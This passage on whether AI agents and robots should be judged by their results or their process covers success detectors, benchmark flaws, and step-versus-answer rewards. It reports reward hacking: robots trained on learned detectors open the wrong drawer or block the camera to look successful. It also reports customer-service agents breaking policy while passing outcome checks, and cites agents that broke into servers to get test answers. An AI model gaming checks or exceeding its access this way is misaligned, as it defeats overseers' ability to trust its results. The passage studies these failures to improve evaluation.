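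Reward models are detectors whose scores serve as rewards when a robot learns. *Robometer* (2026) presents one trained on robot video. In a test on 279 attempts reported in *TOPReward* (2026), it scored 0.930, while a general model with no training in success detection scored 0.965. *RoboReward* (2026) presents two more reward models, which ranked first and fourth of 22 on the paper's own benchmark.

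Such results may not carry over to other people's robots. Navasardyan and colleagues tested thirteen detectors on 2,197 attempts. The larger RoboReward model had a balanced accuracy of 62 per cent, compared with about 68 per cent for the general model it was built from. All five detectors trained specially on robot failures scored below their starting models, two of them by less than half a percentage point. The best of the thirteen was a general model, Gemini 3 Flash, at 77 per cent. Stronger general models have appeared since, so higher scores are probably possible.

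How well detectors performed depended more on how visible the outcome was than on the type of robot. They did well when the verdict depended on which object had moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on whether two things were touching. None exceeded 60 per cent on a set of assembly tasks that required precise contact.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of one model, Gemma 4, and found that it tended to judge unclear images as showing "success". In one video the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl, although the bowl is empty in every later frame. In another case it counted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. The second error suggests that watching the process can make a verdict on the result worse, because a model may mistake a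 convincing attempt for a completed task. These observations come from an informal reading of a small share of the errors.

### An evaluator that receives only the current scene

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that comes much closer to a pure result check. It is part of Thea, a harness, which is the software around a model that supplies it with tools and information. The evaluator runs automatically after every manipulation. It receives the current camera images and a description of how the world should look if the action worked, but not the controlling model's reasoning or that model's own report of success. It returns a verdict of in progress, success or failure, with its evidence and, after a failure, a likely cause. The controlling model then decides what to do next.

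Wang and colleagues tested the evaluator at 90 moments from runs by three kinds of robot. The correct verdict was success for 30 moments, failure for 30 and still in progress for 30. The evaluator was right 93.3 per cent of the time, and all six errors were false successes, two after failures and four while the robot was still working. A false success is the more harmful error here because it makes the robot stop early or miss its chance to try again.

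Even an imperfect evaluator can make long tasks much more reliable. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a step works, and α the chance that the evaluator judges it correctly. The robot tries again whenever the verdict is "failure", rightly or wrongly, which happens with probability:

r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

With up to five attempts, the chance that the step truly works and passes is:

pα(1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴)

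If p is 0.8, a robot that never checks its work completes five steps in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. With α at 0.93, r is 0.242 and each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, which raises the probability of completing all five to 91 per cent. With α at 0.77, that probability is 68 per cent. The calculation assumes that retries are independent and that the evaluator misjudges successes and failures equally often. The second assumption did not hold for Thea's evaluator.

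### What a "success" verdict is worth

The value of a verdict also depends on how good the robot is. Suppose a detector passes 95 per cent of successes and wrongly passes 10 per cent of failures. A robot that succeeds 20 per cent of the time makes 1,000 attempts:

- Of the 200 successes, the detector passes 190.
- Of the 800 failures, it passes 80.

The detector labels 270 attempts as successes, but only 190 of them (70 per cent) succeeded, even though it judges 91 per cent of all attempts correctly.

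The table repeats the calculation for other robots. The last column uses the rates from *Guardian* (2025), whose detector recognised 91 per cent of successful executions and 76 per cent of failed ones on its own test sets, so it passed 24 per cent of the failures.

| Robot's true success rate | "Success" verdicts that are right, example detector | "Success" verdicts that are right, Guardian's rates |
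|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 17% |
| 20% | 70% | 49% |
| 50% | 90% | 79% |
| 80% | 97% | 94% |

A detector is least reliable when the robot is still bad at the task, which is when engineers most need to identify the robot's rare successes.

A defender of result checks can correct the average. If s is the share of successes that pass, f the share of failures that pass and q the overall pass rate, the true success rate is:

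(q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 0.27, so the true rate is (0.27 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.20. Nobody has to watch any runs to get this number. But the correction doesn't show which of the 270 passes are the 80 failures, and it works only while s and f stay the same.

### Training a robot on the verdicts

Training changes f, because it changes which failures the robot produces. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which they preferred. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Training reinforced whatever the raters approved of, so this could happen without the robot planning to deceive anyone.

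Suppose that 720 of the 800 failures by the robot with the 20 per cent success rate make no progress, and the detector rejects them. The other 80 look like success, perhaps because the robot stops beside the wrong chair, and the detector passes them all. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result about training that rewards high scores but penalises departures from the robot's original behaviour. The optimal behaviour under such training can be calculated by multiplying the original frequency of each kind of run by e^(r/β), then rescaling the frequencies so that they add up to 100 per cent. The detector's score for the run is r, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

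In this invented example, rejected runs score 0, look-alikes score 1, and recognised successes score either 1 or 0.8. The value of e^(1/β) is 10 under gentle training and 1,000 under hard training.

| Training | Successes | Look-alikes | Other failures | "Success" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% | 72% | 70% |
| Gentle, successes score 1 | 56% | 23% | 21% | 70% |
| Gentle, successes score 0.8 | 44% | 29% | 26% | 60% |
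| Hard, successes score 0.8 | 37% | 62% | 1% | 37% |

In the second row, the robot has improved so much that, with the old error rates, about 92 per cent of the detector's "success" verdicts would be right. The actual figure is still 70 per cent, because the detector now passes 53 per cent of failures instead of 10. The correction formula also gives the wrong success rate, 81 per cent instead of the true 56. In the last two rows, look-alikes score slightly higher than real successes. Gentle training still helps, but the robot succeeds less often after hard training than after gentle training.

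Luo and colleagues measured the same effect with a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer. Before training, it succeeded in 17 per cent of simulated runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14 per cent. When they trained it on Robometer's scores, success rose by 10 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 11. When they instead trained it on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by fewer than 2, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

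Two common safeguards, checking the robot's success rate and checking Robometer's overall accuracy, would have missed the problem. The success rate went up, and Robometer separated successes from failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.850. But its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.539, barely better than chance. The overall AUROC was higher because the robot achieved little in most of the failed runs, which made them easy to reject.

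In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, training on Robometer raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube from 20 to 69 per cent. Luo and colleagues had predicted an increase before training. They also ran the drawer programs on a physical arm, with 120 trials per condition. The wrong-drawer rate was 8 per cent before training, 24 per cent after training on Robometer, and 10 per cent after training on the simulator's record.

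These robots passed the test more often without doing what it was meant to verify. A person on the sofa would recognise the error as execution 8, in which the robot drives to the wrong chair.

General-purpose models have had the same trouble when used as judges. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from random behaviour using scores from several models. With GPT-5 as the only judge, robots reached a true success rate of at least 50 per cent on 7 of 40 tasks, and with Gemini 3 Pro on about as many. In most of the failures, these judges gave high scores to robots that rarely succeeded. With the researchers' own judge, trained partly on videos of flawed attempts, robots reached that level on 24 tasks. A version trained only on expert demonstrations had little chance to learn how near misses differ from successes, and robots exploited its errors much more often.

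### Tests that reject correct work

Checks can also fail an agent that did what it was told, as when the navigation benchmark with the "sofa" label rejected robots that had reached a couch. A larger example from software is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems from real Python projects. An agent changes the code, and tests determine whether the change solves the problem. This should be an ideal case for a result check, because the final state is a set of files that anyone can read exactly.

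In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6 per cent of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so faulty tests could explain a large part of the remaining 19 per cent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a September 2026 account by a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed". It also gives OpenAI's other reason, that models had seen some of the problems in training.

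This error matters more as agents improve. Suppose the example detector, which rejects 5 per cent of successes, judges a robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attempts, it wrongly rejects about 48 successes and correctly rejects 45 of the 50 failures, so fewer than half of its "failure" verdicts are right. Its "success" verdicts are less reliable when the robot is weak.

Replacing a faulty benchmark doesn't always solve the problem. OpenAI encouraged people to switch to a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30 per cent of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken too.

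### How much better checks can do

A defender of the result view can reply that all these cases involve bad result checks, and that a good one would make it unnecessary to watch the process. Some of the evidence supports this. In the case of the simulated hand, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth, which fixed the problem without anyone having to inspect how the robot moved.

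Luo and colleagues also repaired the drawer test by changing the pictures. After each simulated run, they returned every object that the instruction had not named to its original place, rendered the scene again and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer now scored much lower, because the new images showed that drawer in its starting position. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the robot's success rate rose from 19 to 82 per cent and wrong stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, programs trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11 per cent of trials, against 24 per cent for those trained on the original scores. But the repair depends on a simulator that stores every object's position, so it works only where the final state is already known.

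An easier precaution is to test the detector on the robot's own failures before training begins. Luo and colleagues labelled between 120 and 512 runs by kind of failure and compared the detector's average scores. In the drawer task, they predicted trouble if wrong-drawer failures scored above the average for all runs. Across nine studies with drawers and blocks, these checks always predicted correctly, although the researchers made two of the predictions only after training. Somebody has to think of the relevant kind of failure first, as with goal conditions in the lamp example.

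Hidden tests help when an agent has adapted to the visible ones. Wan and colleagues propose scoring a robot before and after training with a group of detectors not used in training. If the training detector's average score rises by 0.4 and the group's by 0.1, only a quarter of the gain is confirmed. The method fails if the hidden detectors make the same errors as the training detector. Before any training in the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.61 and successes 0.64. The larger RoboReward model gave both 0.95. A robot that had learned to open the wrong drawer while training with one of these detectors would probably have passed a hidden check by the other.

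Hiding a test also doesn't correct a mistake in it. If a test requires a detail that isn't in the problem, an agent that can't read the test can't find out about that detail.

More cameras help only if the judge can use the extra views. In one attempt examined by Navasardyan and colleagues, a gripper never closed on some grapes. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between its fingers, but two others showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and answered "success". Cropping the images to the relevant part raised the average for Gemini 3 Flash from 77.3 to 79.7 per cent, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote among the three best detectors gained about two points but still reached only 55 per cent on assembly. Other kinds of sensor may help more than additional cameras. Four of the fourteen sources recorded force or sound, which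 could reveal whether a part clicked into place, but none of the detectors received those recordings.

A more demanding human judge can also catch what an automatic test misses. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR paid maintainers of three of the Python projects to review changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected many changes that had passed the tests. This supports the result view, because they were judging the finished code and did not need a record of how the agent had written it. However, human review brings back the expense that automatic tests were supposed to avoid.

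Waiting before the inspection can expose results that don't last. A glued chair leg may hold while the robot takes its picture and come off an hour later. But a longer delay also gives other people more chances to repair or break the leg, which makes it harder to tell what the robot achieved. A later inspection also can't help a robot that has to decide now whether to try again.

Some results are hidden from view. If a robot puts a cup in a cupboard and shuts the door, a picture of the final state shows only the door. The tester can open the cupboard or check a recording of the cup going in. Checking the recording is often easier, and because it serves only as evidence of where the cup is, using it doesn't commit the tester to any view about whether the command required the robot to work in a particular way. Inspecting the final state would not settle execution 6, where the dispute is about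 who moved the robot.

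## Whether a process can be judged fairly: evidence from software agents

An agent that works on a computer can leave a log of every message, click and command. If somebody else finishes its job, as the person who pushed the robot did in execution 6, the tester can usually see this in the log. The tester still has to decide what the agent should have done along the way, and a badly chosen requirement will fail agents that worked well.

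### What the final database leaves out

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced tau-bench in 2024 to test customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent under test answers questions, looks up records and changes bookings or orders. The main check compares the final database with the one the task should have produced. OSWorld, also from 2024, gives an agent 369 tasks on a desktop computer. A program then inspects what the agent leaves behind, such as an edited file.

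Most benchmarks work in a similar way. Chen and colleagues sorted their 64 benchmarks for software agents and robots into three groups:

- 24 are outcome-only. They report just the final result, such as a success rate.
- 25 are outcome-augmented. They also report progress, efficiency, cost or broken constraints, but do not trace these to a particular ability.
- 15 are process-diagnostic. They have at least one measure that connects a failure to an ability such as planning.

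Although software agents leave the fullest logs, only 4 of their 23 benchmarks are process-diagnostic, compared with 7 of 31 for conventional robots. These numbers are too small to support broad conclusions about the field. A test of whether an agent broke a rule could also count as outcome-augmented, so the process-diagnostic group does not include every process check.

Tau-bench's designers knew that an agent could leave the database in the correct final state while breaking the company's policy, for instance by processing a return before the customer had agreed to it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often successful runs contain faults of this kind. GPT-5 read the log of each run and answered six questions, including whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported prices and dates accurately, and did what it told the customer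 it had done. A success still counted only if all six answers were favourable. The table gives the results for the shop as percentages of runs.

| Agent | Right final state | Right final state and no violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 |

Mistral ranks above Kimi on results alone but below it once violations count. Across the shop and airline tasks, between 27 and 78 per cent of each agent's successes involved a violation. Cao and colleagues read all 131 such airline cases and agreed with GPT-5 on about 94 per cent. Some of GPT-5's false alarms came from wording, as when it treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as having different meanings.

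A high count of violations can be misleading. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the successor to tau-bench, and reports that the model broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score. But one of the rules forbade writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which few customers would mind, and the model broke that rule in 128 of 140 runs.

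### Two agents file the same bank dispute

A customer tells a bank about a transaction they did not authorise, and two software agents file identical disputes. The bank requires written confirmation of such reports, so under Regulation E, a US rule, it must tell a customer who reports orally about this requirement and where to send the confirmation. Only one agent does this, but a check of the bank's records passes both because their disputes are identical.

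*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that gives every run separate verdicts on its outcome and process, opens with this example. The missing notice matters because a customer who doesn't know about the letter won't send it. The agent has to follow both the customer's request and the bank's rules. It satisfied the request, which didn't mention the notice, but broke a rule by leaving the notice out. The rule requires a step on the way to the result, much like "Visit the desk only after the shelf".

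A run goes like this:

1. A language model plays the customer, using private facts such as which transaction is in dispute.
2. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and drafts the case.
3. The customer confirms the draft if it matches the facts.
4. The software around the agent files the confirmed draft. The agent cannot file it alone.
5. A program compares the filed case with the facts, which gives the outcome verdict.
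6. Fixed rules check the log for matters such as the order of events, and another language model checks matters of meaning, such as whether the agent made promises it couldn't support. The process verdict is a pass only if both find nothing wrong.

The 120 tasks come from banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Yu and colleagues drew the requirements from regulations and wrote 53 "rule cards", each linking a cited provision to the evidence that a log should contain. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of seven agents passed.

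| Agent | Outcome | Outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5 | 2.5 |

Of 840 runs, 582 had the right outcome, but only 116 of those also passed on process. Yu and colleagues call the other 466, or 80 per cent of the runs with the right outcome, false passes. Few runs passed on process but had the wrong outcome. GPT-5.4 passed on process in 26 runs, and 25 of those also had the right outcome. The gap between having the right outcome and passing both checks was widest in banking, where the rates were 94 per cent and 6 per cent.

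How far should we trust a figure as large as 80 per cent? The fixed rules, which involve no judgement by a model, rejected 137 of the 582 runs with the right outcome. The remaining 329 false passes depend on the language model alone. To develop that model's instructions, an expert had read 120 runs by GPT-5.4 mini, and the published accuracy figures imply the following counts:

| | Expert found no violation | Expert found a violation |
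|---|---|---|
| Model passed the run | 23 | 10 |
| Model failed the run | 4 | 83 |

The model agreed with the expert on 88 per cent of the runs, and when they disagreed, the model was usually too lenient. The expert also found violations in 93 of the 120 runs, so the gap between outcome and process isn't just the result of the model grading too strictly. The evidence is weaker because Yu and colleagues used these same runs to refine the model's instructions, so its accuracy on new runs may be lower, and because their experts were software engineers, not lawyers. Replacing the grading model, GPT-5.6-Sol, with GPT-6 Astra raised the share of 720 runs passing both checks only from 13.9 to 14.7 per cent.

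The ranking of the agents is less certain than the gap. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash tie on outcome and differ by eight points on the combined score, but only 6 of the 21 pairwise comparisons between agents were statistically significant.

### Completion under policy

Office software raises the same problem without a regulator. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, gave agents 375 tasks in three web applications and attached 3,057 policies to them. An agent might have to ask before deleting a customer record, keep out of the financial reports, or leave a field blank instead of inventing a phone number. Their main score is completion under policy (CuP):

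CuP = (tasks completed with no policy broken) / (all tasks)

An agent that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that finishes every task by breaking a rule.

In the latest version of the paper, three agents complete 24.3 per cent of tasks on average, and their average CuP is 15.0 per cent. About 38 per cent of completed tasks therefore involved a violation. WebVoyager has the smallest gap, with a completion rate of 12.8 per cent and a CuP of 10.3 per cent, but Levy and colleagues attribute this to incompetence, since it seldom got far enough for the policies to apply. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

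CuP fell from 18.2 per cent on tasks with one policy to 7.1 per cent on tasks with five or more, while the plain completion rate stayed almost flat. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents cannot handle many constraints at once. But much of the fall could occur even if agents follow each policy just as reliably when there are more of them, because any score that requires full compliance falls as policies are added. An agent that follows each policy 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, follows all of five only 33 per cent of the time. Going from one policy to five would then lower CuP from 18.2 per cent to about 7.5 per cent.

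CuP also measures whether the agent follows the organisation's policies, which outrank the user's wishes. If a user asks for a public code repository but the organisation wants repositories kept private, the agent should keep it private, even though this leaves part of the user's command unsatisfied.

### Grading a computer task step by step

The process checks in both of those benchmarks look for violations. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which steps helped. A check of the final file gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first of nine stages and to one that fails at the last. It can also reward an agent that gets the right file improperly, and the paper cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers to get the answers to a test.

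Wang and colleagues collected 305 long computer tasks and divided them into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. A language model proposed the subgoals and people corrected them. Annotators then went through recorded runs and answered up to four questions about every step:

- Which subgoal was the step aimed at?
- Was that subgoal feasible at this point?
- Did the step make progress on it?
- Did the step complete it?

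Annotators spent more than 5,000 hours, or about 16 hours per task, producing 67,264 labels, and were not allowed to use language models. When a second person independently labelled the same steps, the two agreed very closely on which subgoal a step was aimed at, and somewhat less closely on feasibility and progress.

Few testers have the resources for this, so Wang and colleagues tested whether models could do the grading. The table compares people with the best overall model, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning effort. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" answers.

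| Question | People | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model is nearly as good as people at recognising a completed subgoal, which is a small result check in the middle of a run. It is much worse at judging whether a step was worth taking, the judgement this kind of process check was meant to add. People judged 15.3 per cent of the steps' subgoals infeasible, while the model judged only 5.1 per cent infeasible. More reasoning time generally made the model worse at this judgement.

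Some of these questions are hard for anyone to answer. An option may seem not to exist until somebody opens the right submenu. If a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, graders can reasonably disagree about whether it was progress.

Wang and colleagues used the model to grade 14 agents, and counted a task as successful if the agent completed every subgoal that people considered feasible. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding on 77.7 per cent of tasks, and Claude Opus 5 reached 75.7 per cent. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2 per cent on the original OSWorld but 28.9 per cent on the new tasks. The new tasks are longer and use more applications, so the drop doesn't show that the old result check was too generous.

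The step labels are more useful for finding out what went wrong, because they reveal problems that a check of the final file would miss. MiniMax M3 often missed the button it was trying to click. Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task but spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to it. On infeasible subgoals, Opus 5 gave up after about 10 steps on average and Claude Sonnet 5 after about 40.

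### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

Researchers have compared the two kinds of check for longer in training, where they must decide what to reward. Much of the early work used mathematics, because a person can mark the steps of a written solution.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, trained language models on primary-school maths problems. Rewarding only the final answer produced about as few wrong answers as rewarding the steps, and it needed less labelling. But to get sound reasoning, they needed feedback on the steps or a learned grader that imitated such feedback. Their best results cut the rate of wrong answers from 16.8 per cent in earlier work to 12.7 per cent, and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent.

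Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that step labels also improved the final answers. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder, competition-style problems. One grader was trained on these labels and another on final answers only. Each then picked the attempt it rated highest from many at each of 500 test problems. The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems and the other for 72.4 per cent. The standard explanation, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a reward for the final answer doesn't identify the step that caused success or failure.

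Later studies mostly find that step rewards help, at least for small models and long tasks. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model answered 33.1 per cent of primary-school problems correctly before training, 53.8 per cent after training with answer rewards and 63.7 per cent after training with step rewards. Mixing the two did not beat step rewards alone, and a mixture weighted nine-tenths towards answers scored 49.3 per cent, which was worse than answer rewards alone. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports a similar advantage for agents that analyse data. The agent stopped improving after about 200 training steps when rewarded only for answers, but kept improving with step rewards.

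The main argument against step rewards is that the grader is usually another trained model, which an agent can learn to exploit, as robots did with success detectors. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a reliable check of the final answer is hard to cheat. A step reward can also lead the agent away from the best result even if the agent doesn't exploit the grader. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that training on step rewards is certain to preserve the best outcome only if, at every step, any action that lets the agent collect the highest total step reward afterward is also one of the best actions for the outcome.

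This condition fails in the following invented case. An agent can use the usual method, which earns three points for three listed steps and gives the right result 60 per cent of the time, or an unlisted method, which earns one point and gives the right result 90 per cent of the time. An agent trained only on points for steps will choose the usual method. If the designer adds w points for the right result, the expected totals are 3 + 0.6w for the usual method and 1 + 0.9w for the unlisted one, so the agent switches to the unlisted method only when w is above about 6.7.

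Results from mathematics may not carry over to agents. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to judge whole attempts and were rewarded only for a correct overall verdict. They also became better at finding the first faulty step, but this improvement was smaller and less consistent for agent tasks than for mathematics. A wrong proof usually contains a wrong line, whereas an agent may fail by leaving out something it should have done. In the bank dispute, every step in the log could be correct even though the notice was missing.

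One way to avoid human labels is to restart an agent many times from the same point and see how often it succeeds. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that this does not generally work for robots, because nobody can restore a real kitchen to exactly the same state hundreds of times.

### Good methods that a checklist fails

The writer of a checklist has certain ways of doing the task in mind, so an agent that finds another good way may fail. Similarly, a robot that takes a different but equally good route scores badly against a reference path. Several of the benchmarks contain examples of this problem.

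Yu and colleagues tried a second version of their set-up in which GPT-5.4 could file cases itself. Under the original checklist, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8 to 0.8 per cent. But that checklist included rules written for the first version, among them a ban on filing by the agent, so GPT-5.4 was failing for using a tool it had been given. When they removed those rules and graded the same logs again, the share was 18.3 per cent, too close to the original 20.8 to count as a difference.

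Other requirements are stricter than their sources. The bank's notice must come before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft. That is a convenient point to check, but Regulation E doesn't set it as a deadline. One insurance rule requires the agent to read the policy summary before checking whether the caller has authority to report a claim. That order comes from an office workflow, and the cited regulations don't explicitly prescribe it. In the web benchmark, a program compares the agent's message with a template to check whether the agent asked for permission, so a request in unusual words could fail.

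A defender of process checks can answer that result checks have the same fault. Cao and colleagues found tau-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate alternatives, where the database comparison penalised agents for any unexpected change. In some of these cases, a more detailed check written in ordinary language correctly accepted the alternative. They also found accidental successes, in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the run passed even though the agent never got to act.

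A better answer is to write fewer requirements. The tester can list only the steps that every acceptable run must include and the ones that no acceptable run may include, and leave everything else to the agent. In the temporal logic used for robot routes, the rule that an agent must not file a case before the customer confirms it is:

¬file U confirm

An agent can satisfy this formula whether it asks two questions or ten, and it can look up records in any order. *GroundEval* (2026) takes this approach to questions about company documents. It uses fixed rules instead of a model to check whether the agent relied on a file that its user had no right to see or that didn't exist yet at the date in question. An answer that relied on such a file can fail even if it is true.

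Such rules take little computation and are easy to dispute, since anyone can read the rule and the log. But they caught only 137 of the 466 false passes in the customer-service tests. A program can easily verify that one event came before another, but has more trouble recognising a misleading promise. The tester can use a model to judge what a message means without requiring particular words. One of the banking tasks does this, and includes a note to the grader that the notice doesn't need exact wording.

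Short lists also reduce the effect of grading errors. In the customer-service tests, failing any item, however minor, fails the whole run. If a grader judges each item correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly fail 6 per cent of faultless runs with three items and 18 per cent with ten. Cao and colleagues recognise a related problem, that their own test treats trivial slips and serious breaches alike, and suggest weighting violations by risk.

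No list will include everything a good employee knows. Cao and colleagues say their method can't detect violations of expert norms that nobody has written down. Unspoken conditions cause the same difficulty for robots, and a complete log doesn't help solve it.

### Evidence other than the agent's own account

An agent's explanation of why it did something may be plausible without reflecting what produced its answer. This applies both to explanations it gives when asked and to reasoning it writes as it works. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes unrecorded reasoning and restricts the evidence for process requirements to what a tester can observe, such as the sources an agent retrieved, the tools it called and the changes it made.

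The READY framework is meant to help an organisation decide whether it can rely on an agent for a particular job and how much human review that would take. Each job has its own definition of success, which can combine a correct result with requirements on the process. In the main example, an agent reads a patient's records and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The log should include the agent's lookups of the scan time and of the blood tests before and after the scan. An agent that answers correctly without opening the later tests has no basis for its answer.

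Chatrath and colleagues do use one kind of self-report, an agent's confidence in each answer, but only after testing it against the results. They compared stated confidence with correctness on 375 cases, chose a threshold below which a case goes to a human reviewer, and tested that threshold on another 375 cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. Assuming that the reviewer gets 90 per cent of cases right, reaching a reliability target of 76 per cent required human review of 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet's confidence was a better guide to its errors. The same method could reduce the work of process checks, since people would need to read only the logs that a tested signal had marked as doubtful.

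An agent that opened all the right blood tests, ignored them and guessed could leave the same log as one that used them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect flawed reasoning that produces correct behaviour. A tester can learn more by changing the evidence, as with the chair that moved before each trial. If the tester alters the blood tests in the record in a way that should change the agent's verdict, and the verdict stays the same, the agent was not using the tests, regardless of its log or explanation.

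## When to demand a result and when to demand a way of working

A tester can check an agent's result, its log or both, but someone has to decide beforehand whether the agent must achieve a particular result, work in a particular way, or both. That decision also affects who is responsible for a failure. Lawyers, economists and managers have long faced the same decision with instructions given to people.

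### Promising a result or promising to try

French contract law distinguishes an *obligation de résultat*, a duty to achieve a result, from an *obligation de moyens*, a duty to use proper means. A courier normally has to deliver the parcel, while a doctor normally has to treat the patient carefully but doesn't have to cure them. If the parcel never arrives, the customer only has to prove that it didn't arrive, and the courier is liable unless they prove that an outside event made delivery impossible. A patient who stays ill has to prove that the doctor didn't provide proper care.

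UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome, includes both duties in its Principles of International Commercial Contracts. Under article 5.1.4, as UNIDROIT (2016) words it, someone who owes a specific result "is bound to achieve that result". Someone who owes best efforts must try as hard as a reasonable person of the same kind would in the same circumstances. Contracts often leave it unclear which duty applies, so article 5.1.5 of the UNIDROIT text lists four factors to consider, among others:

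- how the contract expresses the duty
- the price and the other terms
- how much risk the expected result normally involves
- how far the other party can influence the performance

Three of these apply directly to robots. "Go to the chair" names an end point, crossing a quiet living room carries little risk, and the person on the sofa has little influence over the trip. All three favour a duty to achieve the result. "Find my keys" also names a result, but the keys may have been left in a taxi. A robot that searches every room and finds nothing has done all that anyone could reasonably demand. If the speaker has also locked two of the rooms, the case for demanding only best efforts is stronger.

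A robot can be blameless for failing to find the keys without having satisfied "Find my keys". Similarly, if a flood sweeps away a courier's van, the courier has a legal excuse, which determines who pays, but the parcel still hasn't arrived.

### Who pays when the plans are wrong

A duty of best efforts leaves the method to the person doing the work, but a customer can dictate the method instead. American lawyers call a contract term that dictates the method a "design specification" and one that states only the required result a "performance specification". The leading case on who is responsible for a faulty design is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918), although the opinion uses neither term.

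Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans told him where to rebuild it, how large to make it and what material to use. He followed the plans exactly, and the government accepted the work. About a year later, heavy rain fell at high tide, the new sewer burst and water flooded the excavation. A dam inside a connecting sewer, which neither side had known about, caused the break.

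Repairs would have cost $3,875. Spearin refused to go on unless the government took responsibility for the sewers, and after fifteen months of argument the government cancelled the contract. The Court upheld an award of $141,180.86 to him.

Justice Brandeis started from the rule that a builder who promises a result for a fixed price must pay for unforeseen difficulties. In *Simpson v. United States* (1899), the builders of another dock struck quicksand and could not recover the extra cost, because the government had promised nothing about the ground. But an owner who prescribes the plans is responsible for defects in them. By specifying the sewer, the government had implicitly promised that a sewer built that way would be adequate. Brandeis added that Spearin might have borne the risk if the contract had not prescribed the sewer. American courts still apply the rule, and the Federal Circuit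 quoted the Supreme Court's words in 2025.

Suppose a robot follows the command "Go to the chair along the wall" and gets stuck on a cable hidden behind the curtain. The speaker chose the route and so has little ground for complaint. If the command was only "Go to the chair" and the robot chose to follow the wall, the speaker can complain to whoever built or trained it. The robot has no money and signed no contract, so responsibility can only be divided between people.

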